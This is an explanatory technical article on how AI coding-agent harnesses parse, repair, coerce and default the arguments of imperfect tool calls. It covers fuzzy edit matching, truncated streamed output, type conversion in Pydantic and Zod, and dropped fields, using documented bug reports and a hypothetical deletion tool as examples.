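The programmer antirez describes exact matching as a "check and set" operation, meaning that the tool changes the file only if the file still contains the old text the model supplied. The check matters because the user may have edited the file, or the model may have made up a line. Approximate matching weakens this protection. But a model can easily get a space or special character wrong in a long passage, and with an exact tool it then has to write the same edit again.

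Aider tries several ways of applying an imperfect edit, such as allowing for different indentation, finding new lines that the model forgot to mark, and splitting a large edit into smaller ones. In Aider's test on a benchmark of Python exercises, turning these methods off increased editing errors ninefold. The test dates from the GPT-4 Turbo era, and newer models may need less help. Aider also describes editing errors as edits that fail to apply, or that apply wrongly and produce invalid code. An edit in the wrong place that leaves valid code wouldn't count, so the result is little evidence about the silent errors that tolerance might add.

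OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, tries nine ways of finding the old text. A copy of its editing tool in a fork of the project has them in this order:

1. The exact text.
2. The same lines, ignoring spaces at the start and end of each.
3. A block whose first and last lines match.
4. The same words, with any amount of space between them.
5. The same lines with a different overall indentation.
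6. The text after converting codes such as `\n` into the characters they represent.
7. The text without spaces or line breaks at either end.
8. A block of the same length whose first and last lines match, along with at least half of the non-empty lines between them.
9. Every exact occurrence.

The third step is the riskiest. It applies to old text of at least three lines. If only one block in the file has the right first and last lines, the code scores the similarity of the lines between them, but the minimum score is 0.0, so every block passes. The block can also be any length, so if a model quotes a five-line passage, the tool could replace two hundred lines that happen to start and end the same way. A unique first line is decent evidence that the block starts in the right place, but it doesn't show where the block should end. If several blocks qualify, the code picks the most similar one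 and requires a score of at least 0.3.

The eighth step checks much more than the third, but it runs later, so it can't reject what the third has already accepted. defect-tools, another agent's toolkit that ported this chain, describes it as a series of "progressively looser matchers", but OpenCode's steps don't get progressively looser.

OpenCode requires each candidate to be unique unless the model asks to replace all occurrences. But if the exact text appears twice, the code tries the looser steps instead of stopping. Suppose `return 42;` appears once with two spaces of indentation and once with six. The second step ignores indentation when it compares lines, so both match. The code then checks whether each matching line, including its indentation, is unique in the file. The two-space line also occurs inside the six-space line, so only the six-space line is unique. The tool edits that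 one, although the call didn't specify which line to change.

The model then receives the message "Edit applied successfully." and any errors the code checker finds in the file. Before writing the edit, the tool attaches a comparison of the old and new file to the permission request, so a person who has to approve the edit can notice the damage. An agent running without such approval has no equivalent check.

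Other agents are stricter. *seek sequence*, the matching code of OpenAI's Codex as copied in another fork, requires every line to match, so it can't include a block of unknown lines in a match. It first looks for exact text, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, then at both ends, and finally treats look-alike punctuation, such as curly and straight quotes, as equal. Each round takes the first match without looking for a second, so it can still pick the wrong place when code is repeated.

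When the text a model quoted matched several places in a file, the code editor Zed used to edit the first one, which confused the agent, according to Syvokon in *edit_file_tool*. Zed now makes no edit and asks the model to quote more of the surrounding text. It still allows approximate matches if at least 80% of the lines correspond. If several places qualify, it edits the closest, even if the difference is slight, and refuses only when there is a tie. Zubiaga's *assistant edit tool* describes a safer kind of tolerance that Zed added earlier. The indentation may differ only if every line is off by the same amount, and the tool shifts the replacement to match.

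### Misplaced edits and strange file names

Approximate matching can edit the wrong function when two look alike. Yash1927 (2026) reported this problem in Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, in issue #26975, and proposed a fix in *fix(core): stop replace from editing the wrong similar block*. With the fix, the editing tool refuses when several places match, unless the model has allowed multiple edits. It also requires identifiers such as function names to match, so it can't edit a function that has the same shape but a different name. The proposal includes tests for these cases. It comes from a single contributor, was still open in the stored copy from May 2026, and doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs.

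A report about Google's coding tool Antigravity is harder to interpret. In *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, a post on Google's forum, manteins describes an edit meant for lines 264 to 275 of a Japanese document. The tool instead changed a section starting at line 98 and deleted the text there. In the logs of four sessions, the user found twelve errors that crashed a session and one case where the tool reported success but left damaged characters in the file. These problems appeared with several models, including Gemini and Claude, which suggests that the tool is at fault. The user suspects that it splits Japanese characters because each takes up several bytes. That would be a positioning bug, not a result of tolerant matching. This is one user's account, and Google's staff could not reproduce the problem from the description.

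In the most visible failure, pieces of malformed calls became file and directory names. Wu Long's *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem* describes issue #56560 in the tracker of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A user had set up a helper agent with the model Kimi K2.5 to search the web. Afterwards the workspace contained directories with names like `. "path": "`, and files whose names included line breaks and opening brackets. According to Wu Long, the parser, which assembles calls as the text arrives, couldn't complete these fragments and passed them to the file-writing tool instead of rejecting them.

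This is also a single user's report, and the parser may not be the only cause. Trilogy AI's *Taming Tool Calling with Kimi K2.5* describes the same model putting an entire email command into a file path field. A model that does this could produce strange file names even with a perfect parser. OpenClaw's earlier *Agents* (#42835) describes a repair for the arguments of malformed Kimi calls. That repair is for connections that follow Anthropic's format, but the reported agent reached Kimi through the routing service OpenRouter, so there is no particular reason to think the repair caused the problem.

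Whatever the cause, a schema that only requires the path to be a string would accept `. "path": "`. Wu Long suggests rejecting paths that contain line breaks, quotes or curly brackets before the tool accesses the disk. That would block a few legitimate file names, but the model would get an error it could respond to.

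## What runs when the model's output is cut off?

Some calls are malformed only because their text stops early. An unfinished call is harder to repair than one with bad punctuation, because the missing part may contain a field that changes what the tool does.

### Why calls arrive unfinished

Each request to a model limits how many tokens the model may write. If the model reaches that limit in the middle of a tool call, the text stops there. The text also stops if the model fills its context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once. Calls to tools that write files reach these limits most often, because the whole file has to fit inside one argument. In the forum post *FileManagement ToolKit's file write doesn't work with claude sonnet 3.7 & 4*, a user of the agent framework LangChain describes trying to write a file of about 4 KB. Claude kept calling the tool without including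 the text to write, until the program reached its limit on repeated steps.

The connection can also drop, leaving the harness with only the first part of a call that the model may have finished writing on the provider's server.

Streaming sends the model's text in pieces as it is written, so that a program can show progress, and each tool call is incomplete until its last piece arrives. According to Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, a call's arguments start as an empty placeholder object. The real arguments follow as fragments of text, which the client joins and parses when the call ends. The fragments can break anywhere. In an example from an earlier version of the page, one fragment of a search query ends in `5.2 5` and the next starts with `.3`. A program that parsed the query between the two would search for version 5 instead of 5.3.

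By default, Anthropic's servers wait until each value is complete and check it before sending it. Developers can turn this off to get the first fragments sooner, but the joined text may then be invalid JSON. Even with the default, checking each value can't detect a field that is missing because the output was cut off before the model wrote it.

### What a partial parser returns

A partial parser turns unfinished text into an object that a program can use, by tracking which strings, lists and objects are still open and closing them where the text stops. Given `{"path": "notes.md", "content": "Dear`, it adds a closing quote and brace, so an editor can show the word "Dear" while the rest of the text arrives. A wrong value on the screen does little harm because the next fragment corrects it, but running a tool on the same object is dangerous because nothing in the object shows that it is unfinished.

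Suppose the model is writing these arguments for `delete_records`:

```
{"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 365, "dry_run": true}
```

The text stops after the second digit of 365, and a partial parser closes the object:

```
{"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 36}
```

This passes validation, because both required fields are present and 36 is an integer. `dry_run` takes its default value, false. The tool therefore deletes every session more than 36 days old, although the complete call would only have counted those more than a year old.

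If the output is cut off partway through a number, 365 can become 36 or 3. Each lost digit makes a positive integer about ten times smaller. A smaller `limit` makes the tool do less, but a smaller `older_than_days` makes it delete more. Even if the full output had specified a real deletion, changing 365 to 36 would delete another 329 days of sessions.

The outcome depends on where the text stops:

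| End of the text | What the tool does once the parser closes the object |
| --- | --- |
| `"table": "sess` | Nothing, because validation fails without `older_than_days` |
| `"older_than_days": 3` | Deletes sessions older than 3 days |
| `"older_than_days": 365` | Deletes sessions older than 365 days |
| `"dry_run": tr` | Counts sessions if the parser completes the word, deletes them if it drops the word |

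Cut-off numbers are especially hard to detect because JSON doesn't mark where a number ends. An unfinished string lacks its closing quote, and `tr` can only become `true`, but `36` could be a whole number or the start of a longer one. A partial parser could leave a number out until a comma or bracket follows it. That would prevent the 36, but it wouldn't fix the third row if a comma had arrived after 365, because `dry_run` would still be missing. Making `dry_run` a required field would help there.

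An output limit stops the model between tokens, so it can split the number 365 only if the model writes it as more than one token. A dropped connection can split the number even if it is a single token.

As part of a wider study of disagreements between parsers, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026, *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*) cut the arguments of tool calls at ten points and gave the truncated text to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, LangChain's partial parser closed the object and returned 1. Another framework, which the authors don't name because their report to its maintainers is still open, passed the unparsed text on as a string. Python's standard parser, in strict mode, and two Go parsers rejected the text. The test shows that widely used code can return the wrong number, but because each parser was run on its own, it doesn't show that a LangChain agent would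 go on to run a tool with the 1.

### Half-written file paths in Roo Code

Roo Code, an open-source coding agent, acted on half-finished arguments. In December 2025, Sonic-Ninja reported in *write_to_file truncates filenames at special characters before file extensions* that Roo Code was cutting short the names of new files. `worker-service.ts` became `worker-`, `WorkerService.ts` became `WorkerService.` and `09-testing.md` became `09`. Sonic-Ninja suspected that the program was mishandling hyphens and periods.

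daniel-lxs (2025), in *fix*, a proposed code change, gave a different explanation. Roo Code's partial parser could return `sr` when the full path was going to be `src/core/prompts/sections/skills.ts`, and Roo Code then created a file at the short path. This would also explain why punctuation looked responsible. Models' tokens often end at a hyphen or period, so the fragments of a stream probably do too.

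The code that handled unfinished calls mainly showed the user a preview, but it also created directories and opened the new file. As a result, an error that would otherwise have affected only the preview, and only temporarily, had lasting effects on disk.

The proposed fix would have made Roo Code wait to create the file until the path was the same in two updates in a row. A maintainer closed the proposal the day it appeared, in favor of another one, but Roo Code still adopted the waiting rule. A later merged change moved the rule into code shared by all the tools and applied it to four more editing tools. The release notes for version 3.39.1, from January 8, list a fix for truncated paths on the screen, which had made it harder for users to confirm which file the agent was editing (Roo Code, 2026).

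The rule is still a guess based on timing. If two updates arrive without adding anything to the path, an incomplete path looks finished. The closing quote would be better evidence, but a partial parser's output doesn't show whether the model or the parser added it.

daniel-lxs also described a second way for a half-written path to survive. Roo Code could copy a call's arguments while they were still arriving, then use that old copy after the call was complete. The proposal made the program read the arguments again at the end. A reviewer asked whether this part was necessary and doubted the explanation, so this diagnosis is less certain than the first.

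An old copy could also lack a file's content if the program made the copy after the path arrived but before the content did. Validation should catch that, as long as it checks the same copy that the tool will use. According to Roo Code (2025), version 3.35.4 had already begun passing malformed calls on to validation, which reports missing parameters. Before that fix, such calls could make the program hang.

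Content can also be missing because the model ran out of output tokens. According to *fix* (roomote-v0, 2026), a proposal by a Roo Code bot, Roo Code did reject these calls, but it told the model only that `content` was missing and to try again. The model then tried to write the same long file and hit the same limit, until Roo Code stopped after its default of three mistakes in a row. The bot proposed telling the model the likely cause and suggesting that it create a smaller file first, then extend it with edits. The proposal was still open in March 2026, and the maintainers archived the project in May, so the change may never have reached users.

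According to Roo Code, an early release, 2.2.21, tried to catch truncated files by comparing a file's length with its predicted length. Version 3.35.4 removed a `line_count` field from the file-writing tool, partly because wrong counts could cause errors. That field probably held the prediction. If so, the model had to estimate how long a file would be, and its estimate could be wrong even when the whole file arrived.

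### Repairing a truncated call

When OpenCode can't parse a call, it sends the call to a tool named `invalid`, which returns an error to the model. Two contributors proposed trying to repair such calls first. *fix(opencode): retry transient provider failures and tool-call diff/input errors* (pkellyuk, 2026) was meant to fix malformed or truncated arguments "so tool execution can continue". *fix(opencode): repair malformed JSON in tool call arguments* (ahamza360, 2026) proposed closing open strings and brackets, completing nested structures, and untangling JSON objects that overlap or appear twice. Calls it couldn't repair would still go to `invalid`.

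Going by their public records, neither proposal was merged in that form. The one from pkellyuk was still open in March 2026, and ahamza360 replaced the other with a revised version in April.

Closing the brackets on cut-off output would be risky for OpenCode's editing tool. Suppose a model is replacing a thirty-line function, and its output stops after the first line of the new version. The old text is complete, so it matches the file exactly. The repair closes the string, and the tool replaces the whole function with that one line. Stricter matching would not prevent this, because the tool has found the right place.

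In May 2026, BitFun, another coding agent, merged a repair that closes open strings and brackets only in calls that write a file or notebook (nonoqing, 2026, *feat(ai-adapters,agentic): recover Write tool args truncated by max_tokens*). It doesn't repair text that stops after a comma or colon, because it would have to invent what comes next. When the repair succeeds, the tool's result begins with a warning to the model to continue the file in another call without rewriting what is already there.

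BitFun still rejects truncated shell commands and edits, with an error that mentions the output limit. This is sensible, because a command to delete `build/cache` might be cut off at `build` and delete the whole directory. A truncated file write is usually easier to recover from, unless it overwrites an existing file. In that case the end of the old version is lost, and the agent may stop before it writes the new ending.

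### Checking that a call has finished

Model providers warn developers about unfinished calls. Anthropic writes that "you cannot run the tool" if the arguments are invalid or incomplete JSON. The harness should instead return an error that includes the raw text, so that the model can see what arrived. The same page suggests that a developer whose call hits the output limit can "repair the partial input", but it doesn't explain when that would be safe. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* is clearer and advises sending the request again with a higher limit.

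AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* also warns that Claude on Amazon Bedrock can return partial JSON when developers turn off the buffering of values. OpenAI's *Streaming events* tells developers to validate a call's arguments before running it, because the model doesn't always write valid JSON. That is good advice, but the 36-day deletion would pass validation if a partial parser had run first.

The stop reason that providers return with a response is a better check. OpenAI uses `length` when a response reaches the token limit. Anthropic uses `max_tokens` for this, `model_context_window_exceeded` when the context window is full, and `tool_use` when Claude has stopped to call a tool. A harness that checks only for `max_tokens` would miss a full context window, as well as a dropped connection, which may leave no stop reason. It is safer to run tools only when the reason is `tool_use`, as Anthropic's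 example code does.

In a stream, the stop reason arrives near the end, after the arguments, so a harness that starts each tool as soon as its arguments seem complete does so before it can check why the model stopped. This matters most when a response contains several calls. Suppose the first call deletes an old configuration file and the second writes its replacement, but the output limit cuts the second one short. Anthropic's example code would run neither call, whereas a harness that runs only the first, which is complete, leaves the user with no configuration file.

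A strict parser is a useful second check, but only if it runs on the raw text. If a client library has already closed the brackets, or the provider delivers the arguments as an object, the stop reason may be the only remaining sign that the output was cut off.

A harness can still use a partial parser for its display, but it should keep the raw text separately, parse that text with a strict parser when the call ends, and give the tool only the strict parser's result. Any permission check should also wait until the call ends. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend checking streamed arguments "only once complete", because you can tell little about a whole call from checking half of it.

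One of the tests for OpenClaw's repair of malformed arguments sends only `{"path":"/tmp` and expects the arguments to remain an empty object. A partial parser would have returned `/tmp`, a real directory on most Unix systems.

An empty object isn't always safe either, because `{}` is a valid call to a tool with no required fields, and the tool would run entirely on its default values. The harness therefore needs to record separately whether a call is complete. In a statically typed language, a developer can give unfinished arguments their own type, so that code that passes them to a tool does not compile.

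## When does converting a value's type change the action?

A tool call can be complete, valid JSON and still contain a value of the wrong type, such as `"older_than_days": "90"`, where the number is in quotes. Many programs then apply coercion, converting the value to the type the schema requires. Converting the text "90" to the number 90 is almost always right. But some common conversion rules also turn the text "false" into true, or treat 90 as seconds when the intended unit was days, and the result still passes validation.

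### Why models write the wrong type

A frequent complaint is that models write numbers as text. In one example from domdomegg's *Consider type coercion for tool arguments*, a tool expects `{"thoughtNumber": 1}` and the model sends `{"thoughtNumber": "1"}`. Gitea's *feat*, a change to the tool server for the code-hosting software Gitea, suggests that models write issue numbers as text because these numbers usually appear in web addresses or commands, where they are text.

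Models also put the booleans true and false in quotes, and send a single item where the tool requires a list. An article on DEV Community gives the example `"tags": "urgent"`, where the schema requires a list of tags.

Some tool-call formats carry no types. If a model writes each argument between a pair of tags, every value is text, and the parser has to convert it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder ran an argument's text as Python code when it didn't recognize the type. This let users run their own code on the server until version 0.10.1.1 fixed the bug.

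### What common libraries do

Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, converts values by default, which its documentation calls lax mode, but it also has a strict mode. Zod, which does the same job in TypeScript, rejects wrong types unless the developer asks for conversion with `z.coerce`. The table follows the rules in Pydantic's *Conversion Table* and Zod's *Defining schemas*.

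| What the model writes | Pydantic, lax | Zod with `z.coerce` | Pydantic strict, plain Zod, JSON Schema validators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `"false"` for a boolean | false | true | Error |
| `"no"` for a boolean | false | true | Error |
| `1` for a boolean | true | true | Error |
| `"12"` for an integer | 12 | 12 | Error |
| `null` for a boolean | Error | false | Error |
| `null` for an integer | Error | 0 | Error |
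| `null` for text | Error | "null" | Error |
| `"urgent"` for a list | Error | Error | Error |

Some JSON Schema validators can convert too. Ajv, a popular one for JavaScript, has an option for it, which domdomegg suggests as a model.

Pydantic and Zod convert the text "false" to different booleans. Pydantic checks it against a list of words that mean true or false, while Zod passes it to JavaScript's built-in `Boolean` function, which returns true for any text that isn't empty. Zod's documentation warns that the result "may not work how you expect" and shows "tuna" becoming true. A guide to Zod hosted by Mintlify recommends using `z.stringbool()` instead for booleans written as text.

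Converting `null` is also risky. JavaScript turns both `null` and empty text into the number 0. If `delete_records` used `z.coerce.number()` for `older_than_days`, a model that wrote `null` for an unknown age would delete sessions of every age. Requiring a minimum of 1 in the schema would prevent this. In text fields, Zod's tests check that `null` becomes the word "null". A search for tasks with no owner could then look for an owner named "null", find none, and report that every task has an owner.

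Neither library wraps a bare item in a list, though Pi and oh-my-pi do. Wrapping is usually safe, and much safer than running the tool without any check. A Python loop over a string goes through it one character at a time, so if a tool that deletes each path in a list receives the string `/tmp/cache`, it first tries to delete `/`, the root of the file system.

The same call can also succeed or fail depending on which official software development kit (SDK) a developer picks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers, has official SDKs for several programming languages. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave 24 inputs with unusual types to two of these SDKs. For 21 of the inputs, one SDK accepted the input and the other refused it. Both SDKs accepted one of the remaining three and refused the other two.

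The SDKs disagree less than the 21 splits suggest. Twenty of the 24 inputs were integers too large for 64 bits, so the splits come down to two differences. SDK X accepts huge integers and turns "12" into 12, while SDK R refuses both. Only the quoted numbers matter in ordinary use. A developer who moves a tool from X to R would see calls fail that used to work, and one who moves from R to X would stop getting those errors without noticing.

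### When "true" and "false" arrive as text

Suppose a harness doesn't check types, like vLLM's quickstart example, and passes `"dry_run": "true"` to the Python function behind `delete_records`. The result depends on how the programmer wrote the test:

```python
if dry_run is True:    # exact test
if dry_run:            # non-empty test
```

The text "true" is not the boolean true, so the exact test fails and the tool deletes the rows. The non-empty test succeeds, so the tool only counts them. Each test has the same result if the model writes "false" instead.

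| How the tool handles `dry_run` | Model writes `"true"` | Model writes `"false"` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact test, no conversion | Deletes | Deletes |
| Non-empty test, no conversion | Counts | Counts |
| `z.coerce.boolean()` | Counts | Counts |
| Pydantic, lax | Counts | Deletes |
| Strict validation | Error | Error |

So the model's choice makes no difference with either test. Each test handles one of the two values correctly, so a developer who tried only that value might not notice the problem.

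The non-empty test leads to the safer error with `dry_run`, since the tool counts rows when it should have deleted them. The error is worse when the field permits something dangerous, as `force` and `replace_all` do. If a model wrote `"replace_all": "false"` to change one occurrence, the tool would change them all.

In *Function parameter coercion ("false" => False) failures in properly documented FastMCP tools*, a bug report for MCP's Python SDK, davidbernat describes a tool that extracts text from images and can add details about each word. The model set this option to false, but the function received the text "false", and a check for non-empty values treated it as true. The details took up roughly 500 characters per word, making the result so long that it broke the session.

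The function's description called the option a boolean, but its code didn't declare a type. Once davidbernat declared one, the function received real booleans. It's unclear from the report whether the SDK began converting the text or the sender began sending booleans. Either way, the fault was a missing type, and converting the text "false" to the boolean false would have fixed it.

### Numbers that change and identifiers that shrink

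In lax mode, Pydantic accepts a string of digits for an integer field, so "00412" becomes 412. That is harmless for a quantity, but "00412" and "412" may be different account numbers. Converting numbers to text can also cause mistakes. JSON doesn't allow a number to start with a zero, so a model that writes the postal code 02139 without quotes has to write 2139. Zod would convert this to "2139", which is a valid string but the wrong postal code. Pydantic doesn't convert numbers to text even in lax mode, so the model gets an error and can add the quotes.

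Very large integers can lose their last digits because many programs store every number in a floating-point format with 53 bits of precision. This format can hold every whole number up to 2<sup>53</sup>, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, but it rounds the next one, 9,007,199,254,740,993, down to that same value. The gaps widen as the numbers grow. Around 900 quadrillion (18 digits), the format can hold only every 128th integer. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz observed such a loss in one of the parsers they tested. A rounded identifier is still an integer, so it passes validation. If it belongs to another record, the tool acts on that record instead.

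GitHub's *Parameter Type Coercion Ignores str Type Annotations, Causing Data Loss for UUIDs* reports that type conversion corrupted UUIDs, which are long identifiers made of digits and the letters a to f. A task identifier that began with `58aa9efd` reached the tool as "58", and one that began with `3400e37e` arrived as "3.4e+40", because `3400e37` is also scientific notation for 3400 × 10<sup>37</sup>.

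The reporter blames MCP's Python SDK, but the client, Cursor, may have shortened the identifier before the SDK received it. Python's standard number and JSON parsers reject text that has letters after the number, while JavaScript's `parseFloat` ignores the letters and returns 58. In the reporter's log, the tool rejected "3.4e+40" because it wasn't a valid UUID. A tool that also accepted short identifiers might have updated task 58.

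Pydantic's lax mode also accepts plain numbers for durations and times, which can change an action far more than a lost digit. It reads a number in a duration field as seconds. If a developer replaced `older_than_days` with a duration field called `older_than`, and a model still wrote 90 for 90 days, the tool would delete every session older than 90 seconds. If a model wrote 2026 as the start time for a search, the search would start 2,026 seconds after the beginning of 1970 and return almost everything. Strict mode rejects the plain number in both cases.

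Lax mode also turns `true` into `1`, which can hide a bug elsewhere. *Numeric parameters inside nested arrays coerced to boolean*, a user's report about the chat program BoltAI, describes an invoice for one item. BoltAI apparently changed the quantity from `1` to `true` before it sent the invoice to the accounting service Xero, and Xero's server refused it. A server with Pydantic's default rules would have changed `true` back to `1` and created a correct invoice, so nobody would have learned that BoltAI was altering numbers.

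### Field names that software drops or guesses

Software that converts values often adjusts field names too. It may drop an unknown name, as Claude Code does, or match it to a similar one.

Some common tools drop unknown fields by default. The security company Trail of Bits explains in *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* that Go's standard JSON parser ignores unknown fields unless the developer turns on `DisallowUnknownFields`. According to Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, the official MCP SDKs also drop fields that a tool doesn't declare. The schemas they collected for 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers all allowed extra fields at the top level. If a tool with such a schema runs on one of these SDKs, a misspelled `"dryrun": true` passes validation and the SDK then drops it.

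Dropping a field that adds work, such as searching subfolders, makes the tool do less than intended, while dropping a restriction makes it do more. Suppose a user wants to delete only the expired sessions, and the model adds `"status": "expired"` to a `delete_records` call, but the tool has no `status` field. If the parser drops the field, the call deletes all 412 old sessions, expired or not.

In this example the model passed a restriction that the tool doesn't support, rather than misspelling a field name. If the tool had returned an error saying so, the model could have looked for another tool or asked the user. Silently dropping the field gives it no reason to do either.

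*When an Agent Tool Call Becomes a Real Request* (Romitelli, 2026) describes a production system that lost a restriction in this way or a similar one. A recruiter asked for candidates published since a certain date. The model included the date in its tool call, but the date never reached the database query, so the assistant counted the wrong set of candidates. No step failed, and the number looked plausible.

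A chatbot in Drupal's *Hallucinated values for tool calls* handled a similar date more safely. Its models regularly called a field `date` when the tool expected `from`, and the software rejected the call with an error that named the invalid field. Users saw the chatbot fail and the developers reported the problem, whereas Romitelli's recruiter got no such warning.

Matching an unknown name to a known one avoids losing the value, but it can attach the value to the wrong field. Go's parser ignores case, so it accepts `DRY_RUN` for `dry_run`. It still drops `dryrun`, because the underscore is missing. A harness could recover `dryrun` by choosing the declared name with the most similar spelling. But if the model wrote `newer_than_days`, the harness would choose `older_than_days`, which differs in only three of 15 characters, and the tool would delete the old sessions instead of the new ones.

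Dropping the field would be safer here, because `older_than_days` is required and omitting it would cause an error. A fixed list of alternative names, like Claude Code's, is also safer than matching names by similar spelling, because a programmer has at least looked at each pair.

### The case for converting

Most conversions are as routine as "12" to 12, and refusing them forces a retry for no benefit. FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, converts text such as "10" and "true" by default because, according to its *Tools* documentation, the programs that send calls may write values that way. Developers can turn on strict validation, but in November 2026 the documentation still recommended the flexible mode for most uses. Even flexible mode refuses "abc" for an integer, and it refuses an object that arrives as JSON text.

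GitHub's developers reached the same conclusion, but less enthusiastically. *Gracefully handle numeric parameters passed as strings* (almaleksia, 2026) describes a March 2026 change that made their MCP server accept numbers in quotes, which it had previously refused. One maintainer found the need for the change "ridiculous", since agents receive the schema and their clients could convert the values before sending them. The maintainer still thought being less strict was fine in practice and hoped it would help many models succeed.

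Refusal also works badly when the error message is wrong. Before Gitea's server accepted issue numbers as text, a model that sent "123" got an error saying the number "is required". The model had supplied the number, so the error gave it little chance of working out that the type was the problem. Gitea changed both the conversion and the message.

Pydantic's *Strict Mode* gives a more general reason for converting. Web addresses and environment variables can contain only text, so a program that needs a number has to convert it from text such as "123". This argument also applies to tool calls in formats without types. It is weaker for JSON, because the model could have written a number and quotes sometimes mean that the value is an identifier.

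tianpan.co's *Postel's Law Is a Liability at the Tool Boundary* (2026) argues against leniency even for small mistakes. It took decades for tolerated errors to become permanent in network protocols, but a model adjusts to every response, so the same decay can happen within minutes. A habit of putting numbers in quotes costs little, though, as long as the software converts them correctly.

The article's example is more worrying than a number sent in quotation marks. A payment tool expects an amount in whole cents, and the model sends "1,050.00". Pydantic would reject this for an integer field because of the comma. A well-meaning programmer might write a converter that removes the comma and the zeros after the decimal point, which gives 1,050 cents, or $10.50. The model almost certainly meant $1,050, a hundred times as much. An error that mentions cents would let the model correct the amount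 itself.

Conversion also doesn't have to be silent. The DEV Community article describes a small library that records every change it makes. henrypark133 (2026) made an agent convert arguments before it asks for approval, so the person sees the values the tool will use. Recording conversions would make it easier to switch to stricter parsing later. Pydantic warns that inputs it had been quietly converting will start to fail when developers turn on strict mode in an existing application.

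A simple check can separate many harmless conversions from harmful ones. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend refusing any number that changes when a program reads it and writes it out again. This round-trip check also works for other types. The number 12 turns back into "12", but 412 doesn't turn back into "00412", and true doesn't turn back into "false". The check would refuse some good conversions, such as "yes" to true, which would then need a retry. It would not catch the 90-second deletion, because the number 90 comes back unchanged and only its unit is wrong.

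## Who decides the arguments that a model leaves out?

Type conversion at least starts from a value that the model wrote. When a model leaves out an optional field, some other part of the system has to supply the value, and the model may never learn what it was. Suppose a model calls `delete_records` with only the two required fields:

```json
{"table": "sessions", "older_than_days": 90}
```

The call is valid, and because `dry_run` defaults to false, the tool deletes all 412 matching rows. The tool's author chose that default, probably long before this conversation. It was the right choice if the user wanted the rows deleted, but if the user only asked how many there were, the model made a mistake by omitting `dry_run`. Had the default been true, the tool would have only counted the rows, despite the model's mistake.

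tianpan.co's *The Tool Default Argument Is a Policy Decision in Disguise* argues that defaults matter more when the caller is a model. A programmer who connects to a service reads about the optional settings and decides which ones matter. A model tends to fill in what the task obviously needs and skip the rest, so the default becomes the usual value.

### One field, several defaults

The default for an omitted argument can be set in the schema, in the signature of the function that runs the tool, in a repair layer (json_repair can fill gaps from a schema), or in the service behind the tool, and nothing ensures that these defaults match.

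Suppose the author of `delete_records` decides that deletion should need an explicit request. The author changes the default in the schema to true but forgets the Python function, where it is still false. A model that wants a count reads the schema and leaves `dry_run` out, since a dry run is now the default. What happens next depends on the harness:

| What the harness does | Value of `dry_run` | Result |
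| --- | --- | --- |
| Fills in the schema's defaults | true | Counts |
| Only validates against the schema | false, from the function | Deletes |
| Calls the database service directly | None, as the service has no such option | Deletes |

The last two rows are silent changes. The model relied on the tool's description, wrote a valid call, and got a deletion.

A harness that behaves as in the second row follows the JSON Schema standard, in which `default` is an annotation, a note that plays no part in validation. According to *Annotations*, a page of JSON Schema's guide, validators do not use the value to fill in missing fields, though other software, such as a form generator, may. A test case in Go's code repository has a text field with a minimum length of four and the default "bad", which is too short, but an object without the field still passes. So if a harness validates first and fills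 in defaults afterwards, the tool can receive a value that the validator would have rejected.

Validators differ in how they handle default values in a schema. In *Validate Payload node doesn't implement default values?*, a post on the forum of the software platform Losant, Dolf_Andringa asked why a default never appeared in the data. According to the reply, Losant's validator treats defaults as annotations, while the validator whose documentation Dolf_Andringa had been reading checks the default value when a field is missing. Neither adds the value to the data. A developer who sees `"default": true` in a schema therefore needs to know which library processes it to tell what will happen.

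Katta, in *The Tool That Kept Doing Full-Table Scans*, describes a default that applied in one environment but not in another. Katta's agent fetched customer records from a service, and one call returned 80,000 rows, more than the model's context window could hold. Katta added a `max_results` parameter to the function, with a default of 10. The model almost always left it out, which was fine as long as the call went through the function. But one staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) still had an older dispatcher, the code that passes calls to tools. It sent the model's arguments straight to the service, which had no limit by default. The agent read the full table eleven times before Katta found the cause. This is one developer's account, written to introduce a library that fills in defaults, and its explanation of the bug changes partway through. The basic fault is plausible,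 though, and testing the function alone would not have caught it.

### Absent, null and empty

A model can leave a value unspecified by omitting the field, writing `null`, or writing something empty, such as `""` or an empty list. These are different in JSON, but a lot of code treats them alike.

Katta's function passes the limit on only `if max_results:`, a Python test that fails for zero and for `null` as well as for empty text. Going by the code in the article, the function would do this:

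| The model writes | The service receives | Rows returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No `max_results` | 10, from the signature | Up to 10 |
| `"max_results": 50` | 50 | Up to 50 |
| `"max_results": null` | No limit | All |
| `"max_results": 0` | No limit | All |

The third row is probably what the model meant. The fourth is the opposite of what it wrote.

The same kind of test causes a different error when software uses it to decide whether to fill in a default. If `dry_run` defaults to true and the harness replaces every empty-looking value with the default, it changes an explicit `false` to `true`. The tool could then never delete anything. Katta's library avoids this by checking only whether the field is present. It keeps `null` because it interprets a `null` limit as meaning no limit.

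That reading of `null` works better for a limit than for an age such as `older_than_days`, where a model may write `null` because it lacks the value. Strict validation would reject `null` there, and the agent could then prompt the user for the value.

### How often models leave fields out

In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz had six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each call a tool 40 times. The tool had an optional field with a default. Five of the six models left the field out every time. The sixth always included it, judging by the total of 200 omissions. gpt-5.4-mini also left out a different optional field in 31 of 40 calls. With OpenAI's strict mode on, every call was complete.

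These numbers fit tianpan.co's claim that the default is the usual value, but they come from very few tools. Omitting a field also isn't an error when the task gives no reason to set it. The numbers are better evidence of consistency. A model may use a given tool's default almost every time, so a bad default would cause regular faults.

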